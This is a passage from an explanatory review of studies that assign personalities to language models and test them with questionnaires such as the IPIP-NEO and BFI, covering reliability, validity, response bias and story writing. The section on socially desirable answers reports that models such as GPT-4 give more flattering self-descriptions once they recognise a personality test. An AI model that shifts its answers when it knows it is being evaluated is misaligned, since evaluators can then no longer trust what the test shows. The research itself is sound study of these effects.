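| Persona instruction | "respond in a way that matches this description" | 1 |
| Biographical description | "I like to garden. I like photography." | 50 |
| Item instruction | "Thinking about the statement," | 5 |
| Item | "I see myself as someone who is talkative" | 419 |
| Answer format | "please rate how much you agree", with a labelled scale | 5 |

The 50 descriptions, 5 instructions and 5 answer formats form 1,250 combinations, each treated as one simulated respondent. Every respondent answers all 419 items from the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the BFI-44 and tests of 11 related characteristics, so each model gives 523,750 answers. The researchers can therefore pair a respondent's score on one test with its score on another.

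The descriptions are a random sample from PersonaChat. The researchers assigned no trait levels at this stage, so differences in scores had to come from the descriptions and the wording of the prompt. If neither affected the model's answers, the 1,250 completed questionnaires would be nearly identical.

These respondents are much less varied than 1,250 people would be, because they are 50 characters who each take the tests 25 times with slightly different wording. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that this variation is not random enough for factor analysis, the usual method for checking whether a questionnaire's items group as expected, and report theirs only as exploratory.

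With the PaLM models, the researchers recorded whichever option the model made most probable. If "3" had a probability of 0.20, "4" 0.40 and "5" 0.25, they recorded a 4. Access to these probabilities varied widely among the other models, so for all of them the researchers used software that forces a model to answer with one of the options. Both methods avoid refusals and rambling replies, but they differ from ordinary use, in which a model writes freely. The researchers say free writing might give a more realistic picture of a model's behaviour.

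### Cronbach's alpha

The most common measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, shows whether answers to items about the same trait rise and fall together across respondents. For a scale of $k$ items it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the items measure the same thing, a respondent who scores high on one will score high on the others. The totals then spread out widely, and alpha approaches 1.

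Here is an invented example with three extraversion items and four respondents, after reverse scoring.

| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The item variances add up to 5.5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5) = 0.93. If the four respondents had instead answered 3, 5, 2 and 2 to item 2, the item's variance would still be 1.5, because these are the same four answers in a different order. But the totals would become 5, 10, 10 and 11, their variance would fall to 5.5, and alpha would be exactly 0. Alpha can be negative if respondents who score high on some items tend to score low on others.

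Serapio-García and colleagues called a scale acceptable if alpha and two related measures all reached 0.70. On the IPIP-NEO, the base model Llama 2 70B had alphas between −0.63 and 0.07. Its instruction-tuned version, Llama 2-Chat 70B, had alphas between 0.81 and 0.93, and GPT-4o between 0.95 and 0.97. Mistral 7B Instruct reached only 0.29 to 0.53 despite instruction tuning.

Item for item, GPT-4o was roughly as consistent as people are. Its alphas are higher than people's average of 0.83 on the BFI in the data of John and colleagues, but alpha rises with the number of items, and the IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, while the BFI has about nine. If $k$ items have equal variances and an average correlation of $r$ with each other, alpha equals $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. By this formula, an alpha of 0.97 from 60 items and an alpha of 0.83 from nine both correspond to an average correlation of about 0.35.

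### Three kinds of validity

To check a questionnaire's construct validity, psychologists compare its scores with other scores in several ways.

Convergent validity is the agreement between two tests of the same trait, in this case the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. Serapio-García and colleagues required an average correlation of at least 0.60. Discriminant validity means that tests of different traits agree less. For example, IPIP-NEO extraversion should correlate more strongly with BFI extraversion than with BFI agreeableness. They required an average gap of at least 0.40 between same-trait and different-trait correlations.

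| Model | Same trait, two tests | Different traits, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The main difference is between base and instruction-tuned models. In each of six pairs matched for size, the two questionnaires agreed better for the tuned model on all five traits. Size also mattered among tuned models, but a large base model did worse than a small tuned one. These results don't show that base models can't write in character, since a model might do that well and still fail to use a rating scale meaningfully.

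The left-hand column compares well with people, for whom John and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.77 between the BFI and another Big Five questionnaire. In the right-hand column, different traits correlated at 0.42 on average in GPT-4o's answers, while Park and colleagues found 0.19 for people who answered a single questionnaire. GPT-4o's simulated respondents therefore had less distinct traits than real people. Perhaps the model sorted the biographies partly into likeable and unlikeable characters and answered accordingly, but the correlations alone can't confirm that.

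Criterion validity means that scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. Agreeable people, for example, tend to be less aggressive, and extraverted people tend to have more positive emotions. The larger tuned models mostly reproduced such patterns. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated with how much its respondents valued achievement (0.74) and conformity (0.73).

This is the weakest of the three checks because the criteria were themselves questionnaires. The model rated statements about aggression, but nobody observed whether it acted aggressively. A model that has learned which descriptions of people go together could pass without behaving accordingly. Serapio-García and colleagues recognized this problem, which psychologists call common method bias, and added a writing test partly because of it.

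### Nine levels of a trait

The next experiment assigned traits directly. The researchers started with a list of adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had found to mark the Big Five, and expanded it to 104, in 52 pairs such as "silent" and "talkative". Words of degree turned each pair into nine levels, from "extremely silent" at level 1, through "neither silent nor talkative" at level 5, to "extremely talkative" at level 9. Each prompt used a set of adjectives for the chosen trait, so a character at level 4 of extraversion was a bit introverted, a bit timid, a bit inactive and so on.

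Five traits at nine levels make 45 profiles. The researchers combined them with the 50 biographies and gave the IPIP-NEO to each of the resulting 2,250 characters. They calculated the rank correlation between the assigned level and the score, which is 1 if the scores always rise with the level. The correlation averaged at least 0.80 in 11 of the 12 models and about 0.75 in the other, Llama 2-Chat 7B.

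A rank correlation shows whether the scores are in the right order but not how far apart they are. Mistral 7B Instruct had a correlation of 0.80 for extraversion, yet its median score rose only from 2.32 at the lowest level to 3.10 at the highest, so its "extremely talkative" character scored barely above the middle of the scale. GPT-4o's median rose from 1.02 to 4.90, almost the full range.

Some of this success comes from the prompt and the questionnaire describing the same things in similar words, because the researchers matched their adjectives to the 30 narrower characteristics that the IPIP-NEO measures. A model told that it is extremely talkative needs little understanding of extraversion to agree that it talks a lot. Still, the result shows that a model can apply a description consistently across 60 statements, including reverse-scored ones. Describing the personality in words that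 the questionnaire doesn't use would be a harder test.

### All five traits at once

Real characters have more than one trait, so in a further experiment each prompt set each of the five traits to either "extremely low" or "extremely high". Combining the 32 possible profiles with the 50 biographies produced 1,600 characters. The table shows how far the median score moved between the lowest and highest levels, averaged over the five traits. The largest possible change is 4.

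| Model | One trait assigned | All five assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 |

Every model's scores covered a narrower range when the prompt set all five traits instead of one, and some models lost more than half their range. Extraversion kept its range best. In GPT-4o it still moved by 3.34 points, while the range for conscientiousness fell from 3.62 points to 2.20. Llama 2-Chat 13B had a median neuroticism score of 1.70 when the prompt assigned only extreme calm, but 3.79, on the anxious side of the scale, when the prompt also set the other four traits.

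Serapio-García and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to smaller models' limited ability to keep track of a long description. That fits the poor results of the smallest models, but Flan-PaLM 62B did much better than the slightly larger Llama 2-Chat 70B, so training must matter too. The profiles themselves may also cause some of the loss. In the list of adjectives, "timid" marks low extraversion and "at ease" marks low neuroticism, and it is hard to be extremely timid and extremely at ease at once. A person asked to play all 32 characters would probably also give less extreme answers.

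### Traits and levels that resist

It was difficult to get the GPT-3.5 models to score high on neuroticism. The 2022 version scored 3.75 with the portrait prompt from Jiang and colleagues, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 3.74 with the adjectives from Serapio-García and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 4.60 with the same adjectives, so not all language models have this difficulty.

Results were worse when traits were assigned differently. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku to be high or low in one trait, then gave them the BFI-44 items for that trait. No model was consistent on all five traits. Claude did well on openness and conscientiousness, Mixtral on agreeableness and neuroticism, and GPT-4o on extraversion and agreeableness. The alphas were nevertheless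 between 0.87 and 0.94. If they pool the answers given under high and low instructions, they would be high even for a model that regularly missed one of the levels, as long as the two sets of answers differed clearly overall.

Molchanova and colleagues also had the models answer questions about their preferences and views in up to five sentences, with the trait set at a score from 1 to 5. A classifier based on GPT-4o then checked the text for the trait. It detected openness in text from all the models. Nearly half of the texts written under a neuroticism score showed no detectable sign of the trait, and most of the models tended to sound calm even when the prompt called for high neuroticism. Claude 3 Haiku also tended to sound introverted regardless of the prompt, while GPT-3.5 Turbo often sounded extraverted when the prompt did not call for it. The classifier usually rated texts written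 under middle scores as high or low instead.

Part of the problem with neuroticism may come from how it was judged. When labelling texts as low, neutral, high or impossible to tell, the classifier and human annotators agreed on only 53% of texts for neuroticism, compared with 80% for openness. The annotators also agreed with each other less about neuroticism than about any other trait.

Molchanova and colleagues suggest that neuroticism is hard for language models to portray because the models fall back on the role of a friendly and calm assistant. This fits the results better than their other suggestion, that language models can't show emotions, because the models' errors were mostly towards high agreeableness and low neuroticism. The other suggestion is also unconvincing because a model only has to write as an anxious person would. In the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, for example,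 one of Flan-PaLM 540B's characters worries about drowning in the bath.

In *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics*, Kruijssen and Emmons (2025) report that low openness was the main difficulty. They had GPT-4o invent ten characters for agents that trade cryptocurrency. Each description included Big Five scores (such as 2 out of 5 for extraversion), a backstory, a way of speaking and trading habits. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini then played the characters and answered a 50-item questionnaire, one item at a time in a single conversation.

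GPT-4o and o1 matched the assigned scores almost perfectly on extraversion, conscientiousness and neuroticism. Agreeableness scores were more scattered and slightly too high. Openness scores were too high in all four models. Kruijssen and Emmons say that assigned scores from 1 to 5 came out as 3 to 5, but none of their ten characters had an openness of 1 and two had identical Big Five scores, so the study covers less of the range than this suggests. The questionnaire may explain part of the bias, because it counts "I have a rich vocabulary" as a sign of openness, and language models have rich vocabularies. For a character with an openness of 3, o1 answered this item with a 4 and GPT-4o mini with a 5.

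The adjectives used by Serapio-García and colleagues did lower GPT-4o's openness, to 1.12, but GPT-4o mini reached only 3.38 when told to be extremely open. GPT-4o mini was thus too open in one study and not open enough in the other. The two studies used different questionnaire items and very different prompts, since "extremely unimaginative" is a much stronger instruction than a 2 out of 5 in a long character sheet. How well a model expresses a trait may therefore depend on the prompt and questionnaire.

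Kruijssen and Emmons also asked whether the agents simply recognised which trait each item tested and copied the assigned number. They think the agents did not, because individual answers often differed from the assigned score even when the average was right. That rules out perfect copying, but copying with some random error would produce the same pattern. Asking for a short reason with each answer might have revealed more. The reasons fit the characters, but giving them improved accuracy only for GPT-4o mini, whose average on 16 accuracy measures rose from 0.63 to 0.70. GPT-4o's average fell from 0.78 to 0.72, and o1's hardly changed.

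They also trained GPT-4o on 130 examples of terse, cryptic replies. Its questionnaire scores stayed about the same, although a user would notice the difference in its replies at once. One introverted agent, for example, now explained its answer about parties with "the party is noise; i prefer whispers of insight".

*SAC* (2025) extends Jiang and colleagues' inventory from five traits to the sixteen of an older personality model. It also adds a method for setting how strongly a language model expresses each trait.

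### From questionnaires to status updates

To see whether assigned traits also appeared in writing, Serapio-García and colleagues reused their 2,250 single-trait characters. They had the largest model from each family (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) write Facebook status updates as each character, on topics such as work, family and romantic life. They aimed for 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM and 1.125 million from each of the others. A text classifier called Apply Magic Sauce, trained on real people's social media posts, then estimated each character's Big Five traits from its updates.

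The assigned levels were clearly visible in the text. Their rank correlation with the classifier's ratings averaged between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model. The lowest correlation for any one trait was 0.47, for Flan-PaLM's openness, and the highest was 0.89, for GPT-4o's agreeableness. Flan-PaLM's most frequent words at extremely high neuroticism included "hate", "depressed" and "nervous", while at extremely low neuroticism they included "happy" and "relaxing".

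The characters' questionnaire scores also correlated with the ratings of their updates, at 0.67 on average. The researchers compare this with the 0.38 that Park and colleagues found for people and conclude that the questionnaire accurately predicts how a model will write. The comparison favors the models because many of these characters were at the extremes of a trait, and a wider range of scores produces a higher correlation.

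Another problem with the conclusion is that the questionnaire answers and the status updates came from the same adjectives, so they would agree even if nothing else linked them. For GPT-4o, the assigned level had an average correlation of 0.97 with the questionnaire score and 0.82 with the rating of the text. If the prompt were the only link between the two, they should still correlate at about 0.97 × 0.82 = 0.80 among the characters assigned that trait. A correlation of 0.67 therefore doesn't show that the questionnaire score predicts anything about a model's writing beyond what the prompt already predicts. A better test would be whether, among characters with the same assigned level, those with higher questionnaire scores also write in a more extraverted or more anxious way.

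The text of the updates suggests that they were easy to classify. One of Flan-PaLM's very open characters writes "I'm pretty adventurous and spontaneous", repeating "spontaneous" from the list of adjectives for openness, although the researchers hoped that a realistic task would discourage such repetition. An extremely disagreeable character repeatedly writes "I hate people". These examples come from a selection of the highest-scoring updates, so they are probably cruder than most. Another character, extremely low in openness, rants about liberals. The prompt for low openness included "extremely socially conservative", so the model may just have been following instructions, though the researchers suspect a bias in the training data.

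Each batch of updates was also written in response to a single request, with no further exchange, and all the tests were in English. The study shows that a large tuned model can answer a questionnaire and write short texts to match a list of adjectives. It did not test whether the personality would last through a conversation or affect what the model does. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), which announced the journal version, includes Serapio-García's warning that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on a questionnaire but "behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks with the same prompts".

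## Checks on whether questionnaire scores can be trusted

Several research groups have checked whether questionnaire scores stay the same when the persona is fixed but the test changes, for example in the order of its questions. Most of them gave the model no persona, so their results are mainly about its default profile. It would take separate evidence to show that all personality scores from language models are artifacts of the test, as critics sometimes conclude, including scores that move when a prompt assigns a trait. A questionnaire that measures the default profile wrongly can still detect a change from it.

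### The 2023 dispute

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models, asking the questions in three formats taken from three earlier studies. One format offered lettered options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", one offered numbered options, and one asked for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). They then repeated the test in each format with the options or the scale reversed. According to the studies they cite, human scores don't depend on the order of the options.

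ChatGPT scored 4.57 on extraversion with lettered options, 3.22 with numbered options and 2.47 with the bare scale. Of 30 statistical comparisons between formats, 29 showed a significant difference for ChatGPT, and 19 to 26 did for the Llama models. The questions have no correct answers for a chatbot, so nobody can say which format gives the true score.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the BFI-44 in 2,500 versions, combining five sets of instructions (including Gupta and colleagues' three), five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders. Across these versions, the standard deviation of the model's trait scores was 0.3 or 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. About 3% of the results were outliers,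 nearly all from Arabic or Chinese versions with numbered options in descending order. Average scores also hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024.

The comparison with people is too generous to the model, because the spread among people includes real differences between them. A fairer comparison is with how much one person's score varies between sittings. Wigler and colleagues cite retest correlations of 0.86 to 0.92, which imply a standard deviation of about 0.20 to 0.26 in one person's scores on a trait where the standard deviation among people is 0.7. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.3 on such traits is slightly higher, but the people who were retested took the same form twice in one language.

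Huang and colleagues think the two studies disagree because Gupta and colleagues used the most likely answer, whereas they themselves used an average. This difference probably explains little, since both studies ran the models at or near temperature zero, where repeated answers are almost identical. The test format may matter more, because Gupta and colleagues asked one question at a time and Huang and colleagues asked roughly 22 at once.

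Gupta and colleagues' published scores may also be raw answers, with no reverse scoring. In one format, Llama 2 13B has a neuroticism score of exactly 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0 across 60 items. Agreement indicates calmness on 27 of those items, so with reverse scoring the model would have had to answer 4 to every anxious statement and 2 to every calm one. It would also have had to be almost as consistent on the other four traits, where it scored between 3.92 and 3.98. It seems much more likely that the model chose "moderately accurate" nearly every time and that the scores were never reversed. ChatGPT's neuroticism score of 4.27 with lettered options, compared with about 2.3 in Huang and colleagues' tests, also suggests this. If so, Gupta and colleagues mostly measured how readily a model agrees with statements in each format, rather than how extraverted or anxious it appears.

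### PERSIST

The largest test of this kind is PERSIST, which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues describe in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026). They collected over two million answers from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models rated 71 statements from two questionnaires, the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The researchers shuffled the statements into 250 orders and reworded each one 100 times. They also varied the persona, whether the model reasoned before answering, and whether it could see its earlier answers. Except in the reasoning tests, they set the temperature to zero, so differences between runs came from changes to the test.

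Tosato and colleagues mainly measure the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question. It fell as models got larger, but stayed above 0.3 points in models with over 400 billion parameters. That is a fairly small variation, since a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the other time has a standard deviation of 0.3. A BFI trait score also averages eight to ten answers, so some of the variation cancels out. Huang and colleagues report a similar figure for whole trait scores, which indicates greater instability. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, but differences of this size on a questionnaire can't support such a broad conclusion.

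Rewording and conversation history had different effects in small and large models:

| Change to the test | 19 models under 50 billion parameters | 4 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the questions as well as shuffling them | No clear effect (p = 0.24) | More variable (p < 0.01) |
| Letting the model see its earlier answers | More variable (p < 0.001) | Less variable (p < 0.001) |

Perhaps the larger models use their earlier answers to stay consistent, while an odd early answer skews the smaller models' later answers.

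Reasoning made answers more variable in Qwen 3, DeepSeek and two proprietary models that the researchers added for this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (p < 0.01 in each family). In OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, variability rose with the amount of reasoning. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces a different justification each time and then follows it to a different answer. These tests ran at a temperature of 0.6, so a long chain of reasoning had many chances to diverge. Average scores may still be steady. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that temperature and reasoning effort changed the spread of BFI scores in GPT models but left the averages much the same. Over 20 repetitions, GPT-5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.37.

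Personas had large effects on the scores themselves. Models playing characters with antisocial personality disorder or schizophrenia scored lower on desirable traits and higher on undesirable ones than they did as an assistant (p < 0.001). The effects on variability were weaker and went both ways. Answers varied less when models played a Buddhist monk and more when they played the character with schizophrenia (both p < 0.05). The erratic answers might be in character, because the researchers based the schizophrenia persona on psychiatric diagnostic criteria, which include disorganised speech.

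The models' answers might vary because the questions make no sense for software. To test this, Tosato and colleagues rewrote the human-specific items, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers were about as variable as before (p = 0.29).

### Response bias

A model can also give steady answers for the wrong reason. Response bias is a tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one option label, whatever the statement is about. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate it from the trait by treating each answer as

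$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ is the respondent's trait level, $b$ is its response bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The sign $k$ is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. If $F$ is the average answer to ordinary items and $R$ is the average answer to reversed items before rescoring, the estimates are

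$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F-R}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

Suppose that one model answers 4 to every item on an extraversion scale from 1 to 5. Another answers 4 to "I start conversations with strangers" and similar items, but 2 to reversed items such as "I would rather spend the evening alone". For the model that always agrees, the formulas give a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1. For the other, they give a trait level of 4 and no bias. The ordinary questionnaire score depends on how many items the scale reverses:

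| Share of reversed items | Score of the model that always agrees | Score of the extraverted model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A quarter | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Half | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The two models look the same on a questionnaire with no reversed items. Reversing half of the items gives the model that always agrees a score near the midpoint, but it could then be mistaken for a moderate character.

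Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models without a persona and compared them with 20,993 people. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, $F$ and $R$ will be negatively correlated. Depending on the trait, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 among people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 among the models. The researchers calculated that response bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16% of those between people. Five of the models answered all 300 items with the same number.

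Response bias can also inflate reliability. Across 29 questionnaire scales and choice tasks, most of them about risk-taking, the models' answers were less consistent with each other on tests with more reversed items (a correlation of −0.95). On tests with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which a psychologist would normally call excellent. On balanced tests it fell to around zero or below. The choice tasks had the same weakness as the questionnaires, since a model that favours the letter B appears risk-seeking if the riskier lottery is always option B.

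Meyer and colleagues found that some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o, about legal texts. When he turned a choice between two labels into a yes/no question, the number of English answers on the "no" side rose by 31 to 203%. Four of the five also answered "no" more often when he asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement.

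There are two reasons not to apply the 81 to 90% figure to every model's profile. First, it describes differences between models, so if all models were equally calm and agreeable, even a small bias could account for most of the remaining differences. That can't fully explain the figure, though, because most models' estimated trait levels were close to the midpoint. Second, the sample is mostly open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of GPT-5.4, Claude and Grok 4.2, had an average bias of 0.23 across the tests, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. There were too few proprietary models for a separate statistical analysis.

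### Socially desirable answers

Reversed items can't reveal that a model always picks the nicer-sounding answer. Such a model will agree with kind items and disagree with unkind ones, so the formulas above would count this habit as a trait.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested for this bias by varying how many items of a 100-item Big Five questionnaire a model saw at once. With one item per prompt, GPT-4 scored 3.00 on extraversion and 2.87 on neuroticism, close to the middle of the scale. With 20 items, it scored 3.74 and 2.02. Its scores on all five traits moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Going from one item to ten moved Llama 3's scores by 0.98 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and Llama 2's by 0.18.

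Salecha and colleagues' explanation is that a model shown several items can recognize that it is taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source of five random items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test also shifted its scores by about as much as showing it five items, even when it was given only one item. This supports their explanation over the alternative that each answer influences the next ones. It doesn't show that the model is trying to impress anyone, since the name of the test may just prompt it to describe the kind of assistant it was trained to be.

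Rewording every item in the reverse direction cut GPT-4's shift to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree with items can't be the whole cause. The number of items per prompt may also help explain why researchers disagree about default profiles. Meyer and colleagues, like Gupta and colleagues, asked their main questions one at a time, which is when GPT-4's profile was flattest. Meyer and colleagues repeated their tests on the open models with earlier items still in the prompt and found much the same pattern, but didn't do this with the proprietary models.

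### Scenario questions as a repair

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) had models choose between responses to everyday situations instead of describing themselves. Their test, TRAIT, has 8,000 questions on the Big Five and the three dark traits. They started with the 71 statements that PERSIST also uses, had GPT-4 expand them into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, and fitted each description to five situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge. For example, "I'm outgoing and sociable" became a question from someone who walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful. Two of the four possible answers suit an extravert, such as continuing to walk with friends, and two suit an introvert, such as walking alone. Two psychology professionals judged which level of the trait an option reflected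 in a sample of 200 items, and their judgements matched the test's labels 97.5% of the time.

The researchers compared TRAIT with older tests on eight models. These are the results for the Big Five:

| Problem | BFI | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses to answer in free text | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| Answer changes with the order of the options | 62.0% | 33.5% |
| Answer changes with the instructions | 37.2% | 31.6% |
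| Answer changes when the question is reworded | 22.9% | 24.5% |

TRAIT almost eliminates refusals, but a third of the answers still change when the options swap places. Lee and colleagues average over two orders to reduce this effect. Another problem is that many of the questions ask for advice. Recommending a solitary walk to someone who wants peace is sensible advice, so it is weak evidence that the model is introverted.

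Lee and colleagues also told four models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, to be high or low in each trait. On a scale where 100 means always choosing an answer that fits the assigned level, the average score was 85.2. High neuroticism scored 72.3 and high psychopathy 79.8, while the other two dark traits scored 87.3 and 85.4. Low conscientiousness was also difficult to elicit. The researchers conclude that prompts have limited power over such traits, and they suspect that safety training suppresses psychopathy in particular because it is closest to the harms developers try to prevent. But 79.8 is only 5.4 points below the average, and the models differed widely. GPT-4 scored 95.2 across all traits and Llama 2 scored 73.3, so much of the difficulty may have been with the weaker models.

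### Default profiles and assigned personalities

The critics have a strong case about default profiles. A single score from one questionnaire format is weak evidence about a model, and comparisons between models are especially doubtful. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) does report coherent and relatively stable profiles, but it acknowledges that their validity is unsettled and leaves checks against behaviour to others.

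Models may still have stable tendencies of their own. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had models rate words on qualities such as how pleasant or moral they are. After removing the ratings that models shared and each model's bias towards one end of the scale, they found that 4.8 to 34.0% of the variation was specific to individual models. These are consistent differences in how models judge particular words, though nobody has shown that they correspond to traits such as extraversion.

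Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) make a broader objection in *LLMs Aren't Human*, a CHI conference workshop paper. They argue that language models don't fully have any of six features that psychologists expect of a personality trait. A trait should be internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, and it should distinguish individuals, influence behaviour and summarise it usefully. Part of their evidence against consistency is that models' scores change readily when a prompt assigns a personality. This counts against the idea that the model has a fixed personality, but a developer who assigns a persona wants this flexibility. Zierahn and colleagues allow that the tests may capture changeable patterns that matter to users.

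Response bias is a poor explanation for the scores of models with assigned personalities. Each IPIP-NEO scale reverses between 40 and 60% of its items, so a model that gives the same answer every time, even an extreme one, can only score between 2.6 and 3.4. When Serapio-García and colleagues assigned GPT-4o different levels of extraversion, its scores covered almost the whole scale, which required it to agree or disagree with statements according to their meaning. The evidence is less convincing for weaker models. For example, Mistral 7B Instruct scored so close to the middle as an extremely extraverted character that bias alone could explain the result.

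GPT-4o's very high alphas when it is given different biographies support the same conclusion, because response bias can't produce such values on a nearly balanced questionnaire. They are compatible with the results of Meyer and colleagues, who compared different models in their default state and say they did not test personas. A model's answers can follow its assigned character closely even if the differences between models without a character are mostly due to bias.

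Huang and colleagues' tests with assigned personalities support this. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be very high or very low in one trait and again varied the instructions, wording, labels and option order, this time only in English. Scores for opposite personalities still clustered at opposite ends of the range. However, only a direct instruction to be such a person had much effect. Supplying the personality as the answer to a multiple-choice question, or as a short biography the model had written, changed the scores little.

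The best evidence on newer models comes from Okada, Furukawa and Bunji's *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026). They gave 50 personas, each with assigned levels of all five traits, to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model rated 60 statements in character, then saw the same statements in 30 pairs and chose which of the two described it better. The statements in each pair were about different traits but equally flattering, so a model could not simply agree with everything or choose the nicer option. The models completed both versions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a good impression.

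The instruction to impress made scores significantly more flattering in all 45 combinations of model and trait on the rating scale, but in only four with the pairs. Under honest instructions, the scores from the pairs still correlated with the assigned levels at 0.50 or more for most models, so an assigned personality can show even in a format that removes most of the advantage of sounding nice. The ratings often correlated more strongly, but they had the advantage of 60 answers per persona, compared with 30 for the pairs. The shift on the rating scale isn't necessarily a failure to stay in character, because people also describe themselves more favourably when told to impress.

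Okada and colleagues treat the scores as tendencies in a model's answers, not as evidence of an inner disposition, which is the most defensible reading. Gupta and colleagues object to testing one model under many personas, comparing it to one person taking the same test as many different people. Okada and colleagues' reading answers part of this objection, because such a test is a reasonable way to find out whether an actor can keep several roles apart, even though it would be a bad way to study the person. The objection is stronger when researchers want to use the answers in place of human ones. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) argue that simulated respondents used this way must not only produce plausible scores but also vary as much as people do and have traits that relate to each other as they do in people.

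## Stories and other free writing under an assigned personality

Most users read what a chatbot writes and never give it a questionnaire, so a persona that shows only in its questionnaire answers is of little use to them. The status updates that Serapio-García and colleagues collected reflected the assigned traits, but some just repeated adjectives from the prompt. Other researchers have made the task harder by asking for longer texts, forbidding the model to name its traits, or giving it a real person's profile.

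### One sentence, then an 800-word story

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PersonaLLM*, assigned all five traits in a single sentence to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (This is Hang Jiang, not the Jiang behind the Machine Personality Inventory.) In an example from their slides, the model plays "a character who is introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, emotionally stable, and open to experience". Each trait could be high or low, which made 32 profiles. They ran each profile ten times at a temperature of 0.7, giving 320 characters per model.

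The introverted, antagonistic character first answers the BFI-44. The researchers then ask it for an 800-word personal story, with the instruction "Do not explicitly mention your personality traits in the story". A word-counting program analyses the story. If the researchers select the story for the reading test, human readers and two judge models also try to infer the narrator's traits from it.

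Characters with opposite traits scored very differently on the questionnaire. The table gives Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the average scores of the high-trait and low-trait characters, divided by the typical spread within each group. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.8 large.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 7.81 | 5.47 | 2.86 |
| Agreeableness | 5.93 | 4.22 | 1.34 |
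| Conscientiousness | 1.56 | 4.39 | 1.16 |
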